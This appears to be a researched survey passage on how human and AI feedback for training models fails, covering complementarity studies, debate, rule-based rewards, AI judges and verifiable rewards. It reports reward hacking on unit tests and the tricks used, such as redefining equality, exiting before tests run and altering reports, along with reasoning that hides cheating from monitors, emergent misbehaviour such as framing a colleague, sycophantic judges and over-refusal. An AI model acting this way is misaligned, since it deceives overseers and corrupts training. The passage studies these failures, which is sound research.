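A person who gets advice from an AI usually does better than a person alone, but often worse than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, the pair scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever member was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the pair scored 0.46 standard deviations above the people alone, but when the AI was better, the pair scored 0.54 below the AI alone.

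Vaccaro and colleagues review one set of experiments in which adding a person to an AI lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent and the pair 69 percent. In identifying birds, the figures were 81, 73 and 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

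These experiments measured decisions and creative work, not training, and they appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, before most current models. Average accuracy is also an imperfect measure for training, because a human-AI pair that is slightly less accurate than the AI alone could still produce a safer policy if the person catches the errors that training would otherwise reinforce.

Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference on average. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same experiments and found that explanations were associated with better results when people also learned whether their answers had been right. Human–AI pairs given both scored about 0.30 standard deviations above the better of the human or the AI alone, while pairs given only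 explanations scored 0.31 below. The first figure is uncertain, and no experiment had varied the feedback at random. But annotators who never find out which of their ratings were wrong lack the feedback that accompanied the better results.

Another approach is to let the AI decide the cases it is sure about and give people the rest. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), using 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Raters had to mark each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The AI was unsure about 280 of them. It was right on 60.5 percent of those, while a majority vote of human raters was right on 71.3 percent. Giving these sentences to people raised overall accuracy from 87.7 to 89.3 percent.

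Jain and colleagues then tried nine kinds of help with the uncertain sentences. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict made raters more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Only a list of search results and quotations, without the AI's opinion, clearly helped. It raised raters' accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent where the AI's verdict was right, and didn't lower it where the verdict was wrong. With this help, the combined system reached 91.3 percent accuracy.

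As the raters gained practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. The quotations stopped helping, and the AI's full analysis now made the raters less accurate.

Combining people and AI has worked less well on broader sets of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions about facts, specialist knowledge, long documents and deception. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on tasks such as recognising lies and unsafe plans by AI agents. The table's last column gives the accuracy of an ideal system that picks the right answer whenever either the people or the AI has it.

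| Task | People alone | AI alone | Combined | Ideal choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fact-checking | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% | – |
| Broad mix (Xu) | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | about 78% |
| Safety tasks (Shi) | 62.5% | 65.3% | no average gain | 78.0% |

People and AI make different mistakes, so choosing between their answers could in principle help a lot, but it is hard to know which to believe on a given question. Xu and colleagues found that their AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings, and even the best selection rule for each combination averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better source alone.

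Helping the raters also made their errors more like the AI's. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unaided raters correctly answered 36.7 percent of the questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong. Raters who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons for each, correctly answered only 20.6 percent of them. Their overall accuracy barely changed (61.7 percent against 62.5) because they did better where Sonnet was right. But the share of all questions that raters got right and Sonnet got wrong fell from 12.7 percent to about 7.

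For training, this is worse than the overall accuracy suggests. If the assistant resembles the policy, the two will make many of the same mistakes, and assisted raters will approve those mistakes more often. Raters also recognised 89.7 percent of unsafe plans without help, but only 81.2 or 84.9 percent with it, depending on the method. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison is observational, so the help may not explain the whole difference.

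Offering raters alternatives did not solve the problem. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another candidate on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11 and 16 percent of the time on two of the datasets. They could not see which candidate Sonnet preferred, so the wrong answers may have been more convincing.

### Debate

In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that an opponent will expose a flaw the judge would have missed.

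In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on little-known scientific topics. About half the judges started with a mistaken view of the topic. Judges picked the true statement from a pair 41.3 percent of the time before the debate and 57.6 percent afterwards. Talking with a single adviser who argued for one side did not help (51.3 percent before and 48.8 percent after).

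Guessing would give 50 percent, so debate raised the judges' accuracy from slightly below chance to slightly above it. A reward model trained on their verdicts would still learn from labels that are wrong more than 40 percent of the time. A weighted vote among several judges did better, at 65.3 percent. Results with AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

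Comparing debate with a single adviser probably makes debate look better than it is. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that researchers often make the adviser defend an answer it would not have chosen, which makes its advice artificially bad. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites work in which stronger advisers of this kind made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often.

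Still, debate seems to protect people from being talked out of a correct belief. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream views who judged claims about COVID-19 switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 percent of cases after a debate and in 22.9 percent after hearing a single adviser. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, seeing arguments for both verdicts neither helped nor misled raters, possibly because the raters ignored them.

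Training on debates raises a further problem, because the critic can exploit the judge too. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that when an AI judge supplied the reward, peak accuracy on maths problems was 74.7 percent with a critic and 72.6 percent without one. Using the true answers to set the reward gave 77.3 percent. But in early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also limits how well an honest critic can explain a complicated error.

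### Written rules

Some rater errors come from instructions that are not specific enough. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes annotators at OpenAI who ranked answers to users talking about self-harm. Some preferred answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. A model trained on those rankings could learn to give the US number to everyone.

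Mu and colleagues replaced these judgements with small factual questions. Does the answer contain a short apology? Does it criticise the user? Does it include forbidden content? For each question i, a language model estimates the probability φᵢ that the answer is yes, and the total reward is

total reward = helpfulness reward + Σ wᵢ × φᵢ

The helpfulness reward comes from an ordinary reward model trained on human comparisons. The researchers set the weights wᵢ using artificial examples, so that an ideal answer would outscore a clumsy refusal, which would outscore a harmful answer. They needed only 518 human-labelled answers, which they used to tune the questions.

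They compared the rules with labels from annotators who had spent months on similar work. Members of the research team then judged the finished models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. The F1 score in the last column is a kind of average of the other two figures that falls closer to the lower one.

| Safety training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
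| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules had the best F1 score, but the model trained on human labels was the safest. On the 353 prompts in this test, the rules led to about 10 more unsafe answers and about 35 fewer needless refusals. The rules are therefore better only if an unsafe answer is less than about three and a half times as bad as a needless refusal. That may be true for a request to rewrite a rude email, but it is not true for a request about weapons.

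The needless refusals were partly the researchers' fault. Their first model trained on human labels refused every harmless request in the test. Nobody had told the annotators how many examples of bad refusals to write, and they wrote too few. The safety data, which made up only 1 percent of the reward model's training data, contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Mu and colleagues corrected the imbalance before the comparison in the table, but the corrected model still refused too often.

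Rules are quicker to repair than thousands of labels, but somebody first has to notice what is wrong. A developer would have to realise that the American number was a problem before adding a rule about local hotlines to fix the self-harm answers. Rules also suit some tasks better than others, since an apology is much easier to define than a good essay. The model that applies the rules must also be capable. The largest model that Mu and colleagues tried answered 93.6 percent of the small questions correctly, and the smallest answered 43.8 percent correctly.

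### AI judges and their biases

Other developers give the AI judge more freedom. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers. It then uses written principles to choose between pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from those choices. Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what counts as harmful.

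Anthropic has continued in this direction. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses its latest constitution directly in training, both to create synthetic data and to rank answers. Anthropic says it trained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, to behave in line with the values in that document. But human annotation is still among the company's data sources, alongside data from models, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*.

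An AI judge learns from human writing, and often from human ratings, so it can inherit the habits that developers hoped to remove. The judge in the debate experiment favoured length, as human raters often do. AI judges can also be sycophantic. In Wu's experiments, thirteen of them gave up their stated preference under explicit pressure, typically in about 91 percent of trials. The preference data that made OLMo 3 more likely to abandon correct answers also came from models.

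Shared errors are a particular concern when a model judges a similar model. Shi and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet's errors had a correlation of 0.60 with Gemini's, while people's errors had a correlation of about 0.41 with either model's. A second model was therefore a less independent check than a group of people, even though the people were slightly less accurate. Mu and colleagues warn that their own method, which moves safety judgements from people to language models, could magnify the models' biases.

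One practical advantage of AI judges is that a developer who suspects a bias can run the same judge on thousands of test pairs and then change its instructions. Doing this with a changing workforce of annotators would be slow and expensive.

### Rewards without a judge

Verifiable rewards replace the human rater with an automatic check, so flattery and a confident tone earn nothing extra if the check ignores them. This removes the rater's biases, but the model can still exploit faults in the check. Verifiable rewards also leave behaviour outside the check uncontrolled, and OLMo 3's tendency to side with users' opinions rose most during a training stage that used them.

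A model can cheat on programming tests by writing code that redefines equality so that every comparison with the expected answer is true, exits with a success signal before the tests run, or alters the test report. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned such tricks also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Loopholes in unit tests would then be a wider safety problem.

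In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. The prompt described the tricks and told the models not to use them. All four models still learned to use them in most runs. Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In the worst of these runs, the average rate of misbehaviour across the misalignment tests was 4 to 6 percent, though one model framed a colleague in 27 percent of trials on one test.

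Golechha and colleagues also trained models the same way but with the loopholes closed. On two of the tests, most models misbehaved more if they had trained with the loopholes open, which is good evidence that learning to cheat contributed to the misbehavior. But the researchers built in the loopholes on purpose and chose problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 percent of them, so an honest attempt seldom earned a reward. The results therefore do not show how often ordinary training has this effect.

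They also found an unexpected drawback of the KL penalty, which keeps a policy close to its starting point. Models trained with the penalty still cheated, but their written reasoning more often described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. This would have made the cheating harder to spot by monitoring the reasoning.

People wrote the faulty tests, just as people chose the points in the boat race. Human error therefore remains, but it is now in a program that developers can inspect and correct before training. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much of the task the program covers. A unit test can easily check the final answer to an arithmetic problem, but it can't establish that advice to a grieving person was kind.

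### Describing the evaluator to the model

A more experimental idea is to keep the flawed feedback but tell the model what is wrong with it. In evaluation-conditioned training, every training prompt includes a description of the evaluator. When people later use the model, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training, and the developers hope the model will meet that evaluator's standards.

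In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) first tried this on political writing. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model only on slanted answers, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, each labelled with its slant. They then asked it for unbiased answers, which the training data did not contain. An AI judge rated 64.8 percent of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8 percent for a model trained on the same answers without labels and 49.4 percent for one trained with randomly shuffled labels. The improvement therefore depended on what the labels meant.

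Before any of this training, the model scored 82.0 percent, though it refused more often. The slanted data did considerable harm, and correct labels undid a little under half of it. The method is useful if a developer needs the flawed data for some other reason, but here it would have been better not to train on the data.

The second experiment tested sycophancy. A 7-billion-parameter model was given a simple addition problem and a user's answer, and had to label the answer right or wrong. Correcting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1. Agreeing with a wrong answer earned s, a number between 0.5 and 1.5 representing how easily the evaluator was swayed. If s averages 1 and the model has no information about its value, agreeing with a wrong answer earns as much on average as correcting it. Rejecting a right answer earns nothing, so always agreeing is the safe choice.

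When the prompt included the value, the model could learn to agree only with evaluators who rewarded agreement. Harris and colleagues then told the model that the evaluator could not be swayed. It endorsed wrong answers 21.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 47.9 percent for a model trained without the labels. That average includes six runs in which the method worked and three in which the model remained sycophantic.

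This test was also fairly easy, because whenever s was below 1, training already rewarded honesty. A harder test would use an error that every evaluator in the data overrates. The developer also has to know about a fault and describe it accurately. That may be possible when the fault is that raters see only a log file, but not when it is a bias that nobody has discovered.

### The case for human feedback

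Defenders of human feedback compare it with the alternatives developers have. For many tasks, these have been automatic rewards for predicting text, winning games or passing tests, which miss much of what people care about. Debate and AI-written critiques were meant to improve human judgement, so researchers needed working human feedback before they could test them. Many of these defenders have agreed that unaided ratings would not be enough to control much more capable systems.

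Jain and colleagues give three reasons to keep people involved even if AI raters become better on average. People may notice errors that AI raters miss. The system is partly supposed to serve people's preferences, which an AI may guess wrongly in a new situation. A capable AI rater might sabotage the ratings, and developers have more experience guarding against dishonest people than against dishonest AI.

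The argument about preferences is strong for questions of taste and priority but weaker for questions of fact. A user is the best judge of whether a holiday sounds enjoyable, but not of whether the hotel exists. This is a reason to ask people what they want and to check factual claims some other way.

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that relying on human judgement limits what AI can learn. If a rater scores a plan before anyone has tried it, the system learns what the rater expects to work and cannot discover a better plan that the rater underrates. They would instead base rewards on consequences, so an AI fitness coach might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. People could still report consequences, such as whether a cake tasted good, and their feedback could change which measurements count toward the reward.

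This would help with a chatbot that oversells a product, since feedback in hindsight removed much of the incentive to oversell in the simulated shop. But measurements can mislead as much as raters. A coach rewarded for daily steps might urge someone with an injured knee to keep walking. The score in the boat race was also a measured consequence. If the system adjusts its measurements until the user seems satisfied, it again has a reason to please the user instead of helping. Many consequences, such as those of bad medical advice, also arrive too late to learn from safely.
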